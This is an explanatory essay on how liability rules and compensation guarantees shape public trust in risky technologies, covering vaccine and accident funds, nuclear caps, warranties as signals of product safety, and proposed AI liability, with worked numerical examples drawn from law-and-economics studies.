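# Liability rules and public trust in risky technology: vaccines, nuclear power, automated driving and AI

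## Liability rules, compensation promises and what it means to earn trust

Liability rules determine who pays when a product or activity injures someone. Most cover ordinary accidents such as road crashes, but governments have written special rules for technologies that frighten people or could cause very large losses, including vaccines and nuclear power. Legislators proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026. Some of these special rules promise compensation to the injured, some limit what the maker owes, and many do both. Economists study them mainly for their effect on how carefully makers behave, but they may also make the public more willing to trust and use a technology.

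Suppose a company offers a household a new kind of home battery that cuts electricity bills but very occasionally catches fire. The company promises that anyone the battery harms will receive the full cost of the loss. The household now has less reason to worry about money, but whether it has learned anything about the risk of fire depends on who would fund the payments and what would happen to the promise if the batteries burned more often.

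### Who pays under which rule

Under negligence, an injurer pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. *FELA—Negligence Defined*, a jury instruction for railway workers' cases published by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes reasonable care as what reasonably prudent people would do in similar circumstances. So a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist owes damages, but a driver who was sober, slow and watching the road probably owes nothing, however bad the cyclist's injuries.

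Under strict liability, those who cause harm must pay for it even if they took every precaution, as when a quarry firm's blasting cracks a neighbour's windows. Negligence is the much more common rule. The economist Steven Shavell, whose *Liability for accidents* (2008) surveys the theory, reports that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Courts also generally limit it to uncommon activities, a restriction that Shavell rejects in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). Oddly, this restriction means that courts could apply strict liability to a new machine while it is rare, then switch to negligence as it spreads.

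A no-fault fund pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand runs the best-known general one through a public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC). ACC's *Injuries we cover* lists sprained ankles, burns and brain injuries, and includes visitors in the cover. Community Law's *Overview of the ACC scheme* gives the example of someone who twists a knee playing sport, where there may be nobody to blame.

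A liability cap limits the size of a claim without removing it. For example, an airline that loses a suitcase on an international flight owes at most 1,519 Special Drawing Rights (an international unit of account), or about $2,000, according to *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024), an announcement by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. ICAO also gives a "limit" of 151,880 units for death or bodily injury, but this is the amount up to which the airline cannot escape or reduce its liability. There is no ceiling on what an airline may owe for a death, according to the ticket wording in *Montreal Convention* (2024), a memorandum from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

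A liability shield stops injured people from suing, or narrows the grounds on which they can. Many places, for example, have "Good Samaritan" laws, under which a patient has no claim against a passer-by who cracks their rib through an honest mistake while giving first aid. An indemnity leaves the right to sue intact but commits someone else to pay. If a roofer agrees to cover whatever a homeowner owes when a falling tile hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can still sue the homeowner, and the roofer bears the cost.

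### A payment gained and a claim lost

A compensation guarantee gives injured people a payment, while a liability shield takes away a legal claim they would otherwise have. Politicians often put both in one statute, and praise for the payment can then extend to the shield, but a law can include either one without the other.

| | Injured people keep their claim | Injured people lose some or all of their claim |
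|---|---|---|
| **Someone promises payment** | Guarantee only: the UK's payment for vaccine damage | Guarantee and shield: New Zealand's accident scheme |
| **Nobody promises payment** | Neither: a fall from a faulty ladder, under ordinary negligence law | Shield only: first aid under a Good Samaritan law |

The British government offers a tax-free payment of £120,000 to people severely disabled by certain vaccinations. Its guidance, *Vaccine Damage Payment*, states that the payment is not compensation and that applicants may still go to court to seek it. The payment is a guarantee, but a limited one, because the sum is flat and people with lesser injuries get nothing.

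According to Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia (*Workplace safety and accident compensation*), a royal commission under the judge Owen Woodhouse recommended that New Zealanders give up the right to sue over personal injury in return for round-the-clock no-fault insurance covering all such injuries. Parliament enacted this in 1972 with support from both main parties. An injured earner receives 80 per cent of weekly income, within limits, and the Accident Compensation Corporation accepted 1.7 million claims in 2012/13. Critics say that employers who face no lawsuits have less reason to prevent accidents. A 1992 Act restored some of that incentive by tying each employer's levy to its past claims.

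The critics' complaint rests on liability having a purpose beyond compensation. Shavell estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance delivers money far more cheaply, so Shavell argues that if compensation were the only aim, it would be best to scrap liability and rely on insurance. In this view, lawsuits are justified mostly by the pressure they put on injurers to be careful. A fund combined with a liability shield can therefore leave every victim better off than a court would have and still remove that pressure. Whether the pressure is lost depends on who pays into the fund and whether makers with more accidents pay more.

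The United States couples its vaccine injury fund with limits on suing manufacturers, and it caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident.

### Belief, confidence of payment, and use

In casual use, "trust" can refer to three different things: a household's belief that the battery is safe, its confidence that somebody will pay if it is not, and its willingness to install it. A guarantee can increase the household's confidence in payment and its willingness to install the battery without changing its belief about safety. For example, a household may still think that one battery in 500 will catch fire, but buy one because of the guarantee.

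This makes trust hard to measure. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned against reading too much into opinion polls, since people who tell pollsters they mistrust the drug industry keep taking its medicines (O'Neill (2002), *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*). She thinks conduct is a better guide when people have a real alternative, but a poor one when they have none, as with tap water for those who cannot easily get anything else. When a technology comes with a compensation guarantee, even free and deliberate use may show only that people expect to be compensated if it harms them.

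### When a use is worth its risk

To ask whether people use a technology too much, one needs a standard for the right amount. Call a use warranted when

benefit > ordinary cost + (probability of harm × size of harm),

whoever bears the harm. Suppose the battery saves a household $1,400 over its life and costs $1,000 to make and install, precautions included. A fire does $300,000 of damage. If one battery in 1,000 burns, the expected harm is $300, the full cost is $1,300, and the purchase is warranted. At one in 500 the expected harm is $600, the full cost is $1,600, and the purchase is not.

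If taxpayers fund a guarantee, the household compares $1,400 with $1,000 and buys in both cases, so the fire rate no longer affects its decision. If the company has to fund the guarantee itself, its cost is $1,300 per safer battery or $1,600 per more dangerous one, and its price rises to match. The household then buys the safer battery and turns down the more dangerous one without knowing anything about fire rates. A guarantee can also help when a household overestimates the risk. A household that wrongly believes the one-in-1,000 battery burns at twice that rate will refuse a worthwhile purchase unless it is promised compensation.

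The words "whoever bears the harm" matter because fires spread. Suppose half the damage falls on neighbours and nobody compensates them. With a fire risk of one in 500, the household counts only $300 of the $600 in expected harm. It therefore sees a total cost of $1,300 and buys a battery whose combined cost to everyone is more than it is worth.

The standard for comparing strict liability with negligence, set out in Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), is the benefit people get from their activities minus the total cost of accidents. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives a fuller derivation, in which an injurer chooses both how much to spend on care each time, x, and how many times to engage in the activity, z. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when b(z) − z(x + p(x)h) is as large as possible,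 where b(z) is the benefit of the activity. The best level of care, x*, therefore minimizes x + p(x)h, and the best level of activity is the point where the benefit of one more use has fallen to x* + p(x*)h.

Strict liability leads an injurer to that point, because the injurer pays for everything in the formula. Negligence also produces the right level of care, because anyone who spends less than x* becomes liable, which makes spending x* cheaper. But a careful injurer then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it expands its activity until one more use brings a benefit of only x*. Uses worth between x* and x* + p(x*)h therefore go ahead even though their full cost exceeds their benefit. This excess grows with the expected harm that remains after all reasonable care, so the argument for strict liability is strongest for technologies that stay dangerous even when used carefully.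 Under negligence, a court also has to work out what the best level of care would have been, which may be impossible to know for a machine that has existed for only two years.

These results depend on assumptions that don't always hold in practice. The injurer must be able to pay, and Shavell discusses at length the judgment-proof firm, whose assets are smaller than the harm it can do. A guarantee from such a firm is worth at most the firm's assets. Victims who expect full payment may also become careless, a form of moral hazard; a household might store the battery next to paint tins. The formula also ignores people's dislike of risk. Most households would pay more than the expected loss of $300 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $300,000, which is why fire insurance sells. A guarantee is therefore worth more than $300 to them even if it provides no information about safety.

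If buyers knew the risks exactly, they would pay less for dangerous products, and Shavell concludes that makers would then have the right incentives without any liability. When customers don't know the risks, both liability and trust matter.

### Trust and trustworthiness

O'Neill thinks "rebuilding trust" is the wrong aim, because trust is given by other people, who have to judge whether someone is trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand (O'Neill, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a short public talk). The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. In a briefing note, *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) propose a better aim, which is well-placed trust together with well-placed mistrust. They add that in many failures, one side exploits the other's lack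 of knowledge. The buyer of a home battery, for instance, knows less about it than the seller does.

O'Neill's remarks on guarantees seem at first to conflict. The Reith Lectures say that "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* agrees that a guarantee of good conduct would make trust unnecessary. Yet in the talk O'Neill trusts a sock shop because it takes socks back, no questions asked. The shopkeepers "have made themselves vulnerable to me", which O'Neill calls very good evidence of trustworthiness.

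The two remarks are compatible because a promise to pay for fire damage does not guarantee that there will be no fire. The household still has to trust that the battery will not burn and that the payer will pay, and the promise may be evidence about either. The sock shop's promise is evidence about the quality of its socks because the shop loses money on bad ones. If the government refunded every returned pair, customers would be just as well protected from loss but would learn nothing about the shop from the promise.

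*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) offers a way to tell whether people's trust in an AI system is warranted. Under its definition, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how well the system performs would change the trust. Trust based on an attractive interface fails this test. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good predictions, but a user won over by the interface would still trust the system if its predictions got worse. The paper proposes an experiment that measures trust, improves or handicaps the system, and measures trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

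The same question applies to compensation promises: would public confidence survive if the technology became less safe? If it would, it is manufactured trust. Earned trust would fall, and it would also fall if the arrangements for paying victims got worse, since confidence in a sound fund has a real basis. A trustworthy product can attract manufactured trust, as Jacovi and colleagues note of AI models, and this need not harm anyone while the product stays good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate even if trustworthiness did not cause it.

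Even when trust is earned, using the technology may not be warranted. A household may be right to believe that the state will compensate it for a fire, and therefore install a battery with a 1 in 500 chance of catching fire.

There are three competing views of what compensation promises and liability rules do. The first is that compensation promises earn trust, because a maker with a dangerous product could not afford to keep the promise, and a maker who has to keep it will make the product safer. The second is that these promises reassure people equally whether the technology is safe or dangerous, and so lead people to use it more than its safety warrants. The third is that liability rules have little effect on the public and mainly influence companies' decisions about what to build, how carefully and at what price.

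The disagreement is partly about facts. Suppose the batteries began to burn more often. If promises earn trust, the company would have to raise its price or withdraw its promise, and sales would fall. If promises manufacture trust, sales would hold up. If the rules mainly change what companies do, the design of the batteries and the number of firms selling them would change, whatever households thought of the promise.

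## The view that a promise to pay earns trust

Supporters of this view think a compensation guarantee gives people a sound reason to trust a product, as long as the maker has to fund it. Their simplest argument is that injuries then cost the maker money. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and cuts accident losses by $100. Buyers who understand this will pay $25 more for the saw, so the maker fits the guard without legal pressure. If buyers see only a more expensive saw, the maker leaves the guard off. But a maker who has to pay for the injuries saves $100 by spending $25, whatever buyers know.

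However, making firms pay can also shrink a market that is already too small. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson study buyers who underestimate the harm a product does. Strict liability leads firms to choose the right level of safety in every case they consider, but firms with market power then sell too little, and negligence works better overall if that power is large enough. A monopolist restricts sales to keep its price up, and buyers who underestimate the danger partly offset this by buying too much. Strict liability corrects the overbuying but leaves the monopolist's restriction in place.

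### Does liability add anything to reputation and regulation?

Polinsky and Shavell raise a more basic doubt, arguing that liability often adds little to the safety of widely sold products because their makers already have strong reasons to make them safe. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35 to 5 per cent in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69 per cent after reports of cars accelerating by themselves, although a government study later blamed the drivers. Regulators also set safety standards for cars, drugs and aircraft.

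Their evidence comes mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, when American product lawsuits multiplied. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than it had before. Lawsuits over the combined diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine rose from about 2 to 217 a year, and the vaccine stayed essentially the same. John Graham's statistical study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no detectable effect of liability. Graham also examined five specific safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that other pressures would eventually have led to each improvement, though lawsuits may have sped up some of them.

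Polinsky and Shavell weigh these modest gains against the high legal costs of the system. They also cite work by Nelson and Drews, who found that strict liability raised the accident rate of small aircraft because it depressed sales of new planes and left people flying older, more dangerous ones. The Cato Institute's 2012 review *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* raises a similar worry about new products, which may be safer overall than old ones but carry unfamiliar risks that courts judge more harshly.

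The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies measure the wrong change. The firms were already liable for negligence, so the studies show what happened when the law became stricter, not how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. Goldberg and Zipursky also think aircraft and vaccines are poor guides to other products. Much of what makes a plane safe also keeps it in the air, so its maker would attend to it anyway, and human biology limits how far anyone can redesign a vaccine.

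Goldberg and Zipursky add that reputation and regulation depend partly on lawsuits, which can uncover a danger that newspapers and regulators then take up. Otherwise, the market may react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. They also cite a 1983 study by Eads and Reuter, who interviewed executives at large firms. It found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, although the law often gave the firms no clear idea of what to change.

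In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say that they never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics cite no study in which liability reduced accidents. They also complain that Goldberg and Zipursky call the case for product liability easy without discussing the costs of liability.

Goldberg and Zipursky seem right about the studies, because a rise in lawsuits against firms that were already liable is weak evidence of what would happen under a liability shield. But nobody in the exchange offers good evidence that liability does make products safer, so the argument from incentives rests largely on theory. The theory is strongest where reputation and regulation are weak, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that they are weak when a product sells in small numbers, when its harm takes years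 to appear, or when its harm is hard to trace to its source. Many new technologies fit at least one of these descriptions.

### A promise that only a safe maker can afford

A new product has no track record, but buyers may be able to judge its safety partly from the maker's willingness to pay for injuries. Suppose one maker's chainsaw injures 1 user in 1,000, a rival's injures 5 in 1,000, and each injury costs $40,000. Only the makers know which saw is safer. Buyers will pay $150 more for a saw they think is safe.

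A promise to pay for every injury in full costs the safe maker 0.001 × $40,000 = $40 a saw and the unsafe maker $200. The safe maker spends $40 to earn $150. The unsafe maker would lose $50 a saw by copying the promise, so it doesn't, and buyers can treat the promise as a signal of safety.

Now suppose the makers promise less, or a liability cap limits what they owe.

| Payment per injury | Cost to safe maker, per saw | Cost to unsafe maker, per saw | Unsafe maker's gain from copying |
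|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40 | $200 | −$50 |
| $30,000 | $30 | $150 | $0 |
| $20,000 | $20 | $100 | $50 |
| $10,000 | $10 | $50 | $100 |

The unsafe maker breaks even when 0.005 × payment = $150, which is a payment of $30,000. Below that figure both makers offer the promise, and buyers can't learn from it which saw is safer. More generally, if C is the payment per injury, the signal works when

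(safe maker's injury rate × C) < extra price < (unsafe maker's injury rate × C).

A maker gains from the promise only if its injury rate is below the extra price divided by C. So a buyer who sees a full promise can infer that the saw injures fewer than 3.75 users in 1,000. With a $10,000 cap, the buyer can infer only that the saw injures fewer than 15 in 1,000, which doesn't rule out the unsafe saw.

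Trust based on the full promise passes the test for earned trust. If the safe maker's saws got worse and began to injure 5 users in 1,000, the promise would cost more than it brought in, so the maker would have reason to withdraw it, and buyers would notice. If the promise were capped at $10,000, the maker would keep offering it and buyers would carry on as before.

The result depends on how much more buyers would pay for a safe saw. If they would pay $210 more, the unsafe maker would gain $10 by copying even the full promise. The promise also has to be voluntary, as when a carmaker chooses to accept liability for its automated driving system. If the law makes every maker pay in full, buyers can't use the promise to tell safe makers from unsafe ones, although the price of the unsafe saw still has to cover $200 of injuries instead of $40.

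A promise to pay in full can also work like a capped one. Suppose the unsafe maker sells 10,000 saws, which cause 50 injuries and $2 million of losses. If the firm has already paid its profits out to its owners and has only $500,000 left, it can pay only $10,000 per injury. It is judgment-proof, and its expected cost is $50 a saw, as if the law had capped payments at $10,000. The expected cost is also $50 a saw if the firm can pay in full but only one injured user in four makes a claim. In this example, the signal fails if fewer than three-quarters of injured users claim. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, considered consumers who do not seek redress.

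### Buyers who suspect the worst

The idea that better firms offer bigger warranties goes back to a 1977 model by the economist Michael Spence. Grossman (1981) points out in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that buyers in Spence's model have to know how warranties and quality are related across many competing sellers. Buyers can't know this when a new product has only one maker. Grossman tries to show that such a maker still could not fool them.

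He begins with a seller of boxed apples who is allowed to be vague but not to lie. Buyers know that a box holds anything up to 100 apples. They infer that a label reading "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by writing "at least seven". For the same reason, they take a blank label to mean an empty box. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

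Sellers of many products can't prove quality in this way, but they can promise to pay if something goes wrong. Grossman argues that buyers should be suspicious of anything less than a full warranty. Suppose a chainsaw is worth $1,000 to its buyer if nobody gets hurt. With a full warranty, the buyer will pay $1,000. The safe maker keeps $960 of that after paying for injuries, and the unsafe maker keeps $800.

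Now a maker offers the saw for $850 with no guarantee. A safe maker would earn $110 less per saw this way, so the offer must come from an unsafe one. The buyer refuses, because an unsafe saw is worth only $800 to someone who has to bear the injury costs, and less if they dislike risk. The same reasoning works at any price. A maker gains by dropping the guarantee only if its expected injury costs are larger than the discount, and then the discount is too small to make up for the danger.

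Both makers therefore offer the full guarantee, so buyers can't tell from it whose saw is safer. They don't need to, because they will be paid whichever saw they buy. In Spence's model a warranty gives buyers a reason to believe that a product is safe, while in Grossman's it gives them confidence that they will be paid. Buyers in Grossman's model may still get some protection from dangerous products. If each saw costs $850 to make, the safe maker earns $110 a saw and the unsafe maker loses $50, so the unsafe maker leaves the market and only warranted purchases remain.

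Grossman made the strong assumptions that buyers reason carefully, that warranties cost nothing to run, and that nothing a buyer does affects the chance of a breakdown. Chainsaw owners, however, do affect the chance of an injury. The maker of a safe product may therefore promise less than full payment, or ask for a liability cap, to limit moral hazard or avoid the expense of lawsuits, so buyers can't conclude from either choice that the product is dangerous. Grossman was surprised that firms do not offer warranties more often, and he urged readers to treat his case against compulsory disclosure with "extreme caution".

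### Insurers as inspectors

Most firms would buy insurance to back a large guarantee, and the insurer would have its own reason to find out how dangerous the product is. If the insurer can tell the two chainsaws apart, it charges $40 for the safe one and $200 for the unsafe one, and the guarantee still signals safety. If it can't, and expects to cover equal numbers of each, it charges $120 for both. The unsafe maker can then back a full promise for $120, collect the extra $150, and gain $30 a saw, so the guarantee no longer signals safety.

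In theory, competition solves this. The safe maker is overpaying by $80 a saw, or $800,000 on 10,000 saws, and would pay for an inspection that cost less than that. An insurer that inspects well can win the safe maker's business with a lower price, leaving the unsafe maker with insurers who expect its higher claims. The inspector may also suggest a guard, because each injury it prevents saves the insurer money. Buyers who cannot test a chainsaw would benefit from the judgment of a company that loses money when it is wrong.

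But an insurer may find it cheaper not to investigate a product's safety. Early injury records are little help, because the unsafe saw has about a 37 per cent chance of injuring none of its first 200 users. The insurer therefore has to rely on engineers' opinions of the design. For an unfamiliar product, it may instead charge every maker an average price, exclude the worst accidents, or limit what it will pay. Companies that offer to insure AI systems face the same choice. If the maker can't pay the rest, a limit in the insurance policy has the same effect on the signal as a legal cap.

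Grossman thought it mattered that the seller provide the cover, because the terms would then vary from one seller to another. He observed that people could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold them a burglar alarm. Insurers could in principle charge different prices for covering different sellers' products, but Grossman thought this was rare. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when insurers don't vary their prices this way, a buyer's own accident insurance can encourage too many dangerous purchases, much as a taxpayer-funded guarantee can. They credit the argument to the law professors Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue.

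### Redress as something owed

A compensation guarantee might deserve trust even if it is no evidence of safety and prevents no accidents. When a society asks some people to bear a rare risk so that others can benefit, it arguably owes them compensation if they are harmed. A family living beside a chemical plant may gain little from it and have had no say in its construction. If they correctly believe that someone will pay for the damage from an explosion, they have good reason to trust the arrangement, though perhaps not the plant.

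Legal scholars have a related idea, enterprise liability, under which a business that predictably harms people must pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. Goldberg and Zipursky mention Gregory Keating's defence of it. But they have some sympathy with a concern they attribute to Polinsky and Shavell, that the average customer might prefer a cheaper product and their own insurance when the maker did nothing wrong.

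That objection is reasonable for someone who buys a chainsaw, but much weaker for the family living beside the plant, who get no discount. Polinsky and Shavell leave fairness out of their analysis, but they also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, because a firm that injures strangers may lose no customers. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of 1989 when its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska to $23.6 billion in the next quarter.

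Goldberg and Zipursky prefer to defend liability as a way for people to hold those who wronged them to account. In one of their examples, a child bites into a tuna sandwich and a small nail in it badly injures her mouth and throat. A regulator might fine the canning company and shoppers might avoid its tuna, but neither would make the company answer to the child, as a lawsuit would. A no-fault fund could meet her bills faster, but if it came with a liability shield she would lose her claim against the company. Where nobody did anything wrong, as with an unavoidable side effect of a well-made drug, a fund can provide everything that fairness requires.

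Polinsky and Shavell doubt that lawsuits deliver much justice. A company's liability insurer often pays for the harm, and the victim's own insurer may take some of the money to recover what it has already spent. Goldberg and Zipursky give the example of an invented driver, Jones, whose defective brakes cause a crash that leaves him with $70,000 of uninsured losses. He settles quickly for $60,000, of which his lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer $10,000, leaving him $30,000. Goldberg and Zipursky reasonably argue that this is a great help to someone in his position, but it is less than half of what he lost, and many victims wait much longer. In a study of medical malpractice claims that Polinsky and Shavell cite, the average claim closed five years after the injury. Someone who takes comfort from a right to sue should expect late and partial payment, and a well-funded scheme that paid in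 full within months would deserve more confidence.

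## The view that a promise to pay manufactures trust

A household that expects full payment for any fire damage has less reason to ask how often the battery catches fire. Critics of compensation guarantees think this is their main effect on the public: people feel reassured, stop asking about safety, and adopt things they would otherwise have turned down. The argument runs as follows:

1. A compensation guarantee makes people more willing to adopt a technology.
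2. It does so just as well when the technology is dangerous as when it is safe.
3. It does not make the technology safer, and may make it less safe.
4. So people adopt the technology more than its safety warrants.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people were not adopting too little to begin with. If exaggerated fear had kept them away, even a guarantee unrelated to safety could bring adoption closer to the warranted level.

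### Do guarantees raise adoption?

Some of the cleanest evidence comes from a food-sharing app that introduced free insurance for its buyers. A glitch hid the news from everyone who had not updated the app. In *The Impact of Platform Protection Insurance on Buyers and Sellers*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2021) compared buyers who could see the insurance with those who could not, before and after the launch. Those who could see it spent more, ordered more and tried a wider range of sellers, and the effect was larger among people who had previously had bad experiences on the app. Both groups chose from the same sellers, so the extra spending came from the promise and not from better food.

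Not every promise to pay has this effect. Luo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Roberts of an online marketplace for tractors and farm machinery, where a money-back promise had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Buyers may have doubted the promise.

People also cut back on a risky activity when they lose a guarantee. In 1994 the US Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old, so owners could no longer sue over a crash once their planes passed that age. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that owners flew these planes less often, and less often at night, than similar planes whose manufacturers were still liable. They did so even though a crash can kill the pilot, a risk one might expect to matter far more to them than the right to sue.

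In theory, a guarantee can put people off using a technology. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as an architect, who uses an AI system for work that could injure other people. If the AI's developer has to pay for injuries, architects have an extra reason to use it, because the liability shifts away from them. But they also know that they will then have little reason to check its output, and that a collapsed bridge would ruin their reputation whoever paid the damages. Some will therefore avoid the AI. The first premise is probably true of most guarantees that people notice and believe, except where the user could lose something that money doesn't cover.

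### Would people adopt a dangerous technology just as readily?

As in the battery and chainsaw examples, a promise that the maker funds costs more as accidents rise, but a promise that somebody else funds does not cost the user more.

In the early twentieth century, several US states insured the deposits of some banks and not others. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, show that uninsured banks had kept their risks down because depositors might otherwise take their money elsewhere. Without that restraint, insured banks took more risks and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. The Cato Institute's short version, also titled *Stealing Deposits*, adds that deposits flowed most strongly to insured banks in the counties where a wartime rise in farm prices had the biggest effect, and that the banks lent out most of the money. When prices fell in the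 early 1920s, the insurance systems collapsed and depositors lost money.

These depositors closely fit the critics' account. They seem to have believed in the guarantee, and their belief drew money to banks that were becoming more dangerous. They were also wrong about the guarantee, so even their confidence that they would be paid was misplaced.

Customers sometimes notice when a guarantee attracts worse sellers. Eachnet, an early Chinese equivalent of eBay, began refunding cheated buyers in October 2001. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, found that more generous refunds were associated with fewer completed sales and slower growth in the number of sellers and listings. They think buyers came to expect more cheating and stayed away, which is the opposite of what the second premise predicts.

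### Does a guarantee change how safe the technology is?

Eachnet is also a good test of the third premise, because the platform paid the refunds. It gave sellers it found guilty of cheating a public warning but no fine, and expelled them after three warnings. Cai and colleagues model a market with some honest sellers and some who cheat whenever it is profitable. In the model, refunds make buyers willing to pay more. This raises prices, which benefits would-be cheats more than honest sellers, so more cheats enter the market and those already there cheat more often.

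The first scheme paid up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98 per cent of completed sales. In September 2002 Eachnet cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and stopped refunding the first 100, so buyers of very cheap items lost all protection while buyers of mid-priced ones kept most of it. Cai and colleagues could therefore compare goods at different prices. Where protection was more generous, sellers received less positive feedback and more warnings. Refunds give cheated buyers a reason to complain, which could increase warnings even if sellers behaved no worse, but this does not explain the drop in positive feedback as easily.

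On eBay itself, buyer protection had the opposite effect. Hui and colleagues, in *Reputation and Regulations* (2016), found that it raised the quality of sellers, drove out more of the bad ones, and increased total welfare by an estimated 2.9 per cent. The difference would make sense if eBay's sellers bore more of the cost of their bad sales than Eachnet's did. Luo and colleagues found no increase in complaints or prices after the food app introduced its insurance, but they looked only at the short run, and it takes time for cheats to start using a platform.

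Safety can suffer even when makers do pay. Liability costs left Americans flying older small aircraft, and Nelson and Drews (2008) estimate in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent. Some people also turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. The third premise therefore holds for some guarantees but not others, and the source of the money seems to matter a good deal.

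### How much adoption is too much?

Suppose 1,000 people are considering a product, and the value they place on it above its ordinary price is spread evenly from $0 to $100. One use in 1,000 does $40,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $40 per use, and adoption is warranted for the 600 people whose extra value is more than $40. Each person buys the product if their extra value exceeds any price rise plus the uncompensated harm they expect to suffer.

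| Who pays for the harm | Who suffers it | What users believe | Adopters | Loss compared with warranted adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, in full | Anyone | Anything | 600 | None |
| Taxpayers, in full | Anyone | Anything | 1,000 | $8,000 |
| Maker, up to $10,000 | Bystanders | Anything | 900 | $4,500 |
| Maker, up to $10,000 | Users | The true risk | 600 | None |
| Nobody | Bystanders | Anything | 1,000 | $8,000 |
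| Nobody | Users | Four times the true risk | 0 | $18,000 |

When the maker pays for all the harm, it raises the price by $40, and only the 600 people who should buy the product do. When taxpayers pay instead, the price does not rise and all 1,000 people buy, 400 too many. Those 400 value the product at $20 on average, but each of their uses causes $40 of expected harm, so society loses an average of $20 on each of them, or $8,000 in total.

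With liability capped at $10,000, the maker bears only $10 of the $40 in expected harm. It raises its price by $10, and 900 people buy. The 300 extra buyers value the product at $25 on average, so each of their purchases causes a net loss to society of $15, or $4,500 in total. If the users are the victims and know the risk, the cap does no harm in this example, because each buyer adds the missing $30 to the price before deciding. Caps cause overuse when the uncompensated harm falls on other people or when users are unaware of it.

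The last row shows the case that critics leave out. Users who think the risk is four times its true size, and expect no compensation, put the expected harm at $160. Nobody buys, and society forgoes an average gain of $30 for each of 600 people. A maker-funded guarantee raises adoption to 600 even if users still overestimate the risk. A taxpayer-funded guarantee raises it to 1,000, which is more than is efficient but still $10,000 better for society than nobody buying. If the promise is capped at $10,000, nobody buys, because users would face a $10 price rise and still expect $120 in uncompensated losses.

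If accidents become twice as common, warranted adoption falls to 200. If the maker pays in full, the price rise doubles to $80 and adoption also falls to 200, as it should if the public's confidence is earned. If taxpayers pay, all 1,000 still buy and the loss grows from $8,000 to $32,000. With a cap and injured bystanders, adoption falls only from 900 to 800, so confidence responds to the danger, but far too weakly.

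So whether the critics' conclusion is right depends on who funds the promise, who suffers the harm and what people believed beforehand. The table also suggests that they sometimes blame the wrong thing. When bystanders are the victims and nobody compensates them, all 1,000 people buy, as they do when taxpayers pay. The overuse happens because the maker doesn't pay for the harm, and a public fund at least pays the injured. The fund could still encourage overuse if it led neighbours to drop their objections to a factory or a power station. Nuclear liability caps spare operators part of the cost of an accident, and economists have tried to estimate the size of this subsidy.

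### Death and other harm that money cannot repair

The example assumes that a payment of $40,000 makes up for $40,000 of harm. That is roughly true of a burnt kitchen but not of a death, because the money goes to someone other than the person who died.

Suppose a product kills one user in a million, and each user would pay $10 to remove that risk. If the maker promises $1 million to the family of anyone killed, the promise costs it $1 per user, and the price rises by $1. The price leaves out the other $9 of the risk's cost to each user. Buyers who understand the risk will add it back themselves, but those who hear "full compensation" and stop thinking about the risk will not. The maker then has too little reason to prevent the deaths, because doing so saves it only $1 per user.

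The limits of compensation weaken the critics' case as well as their opponents'. If people know that money can't make up for death or permanent brain damage, a guarantee of payment will do little to make them accept a serious risk of either, and they will still ask whether the technology is safe. Guarantees are most likely to manufacture trust where the possible harm is moderate or where people don't think about the worst cases.

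### Makers who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how firms that couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause decide which risks to take. Someone with assets of $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. For the same reason, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe. Shavell thinks that negligence gives such firms a better reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful firm escapes liability entirely under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. But negligence still lets careful firms build too many plants.

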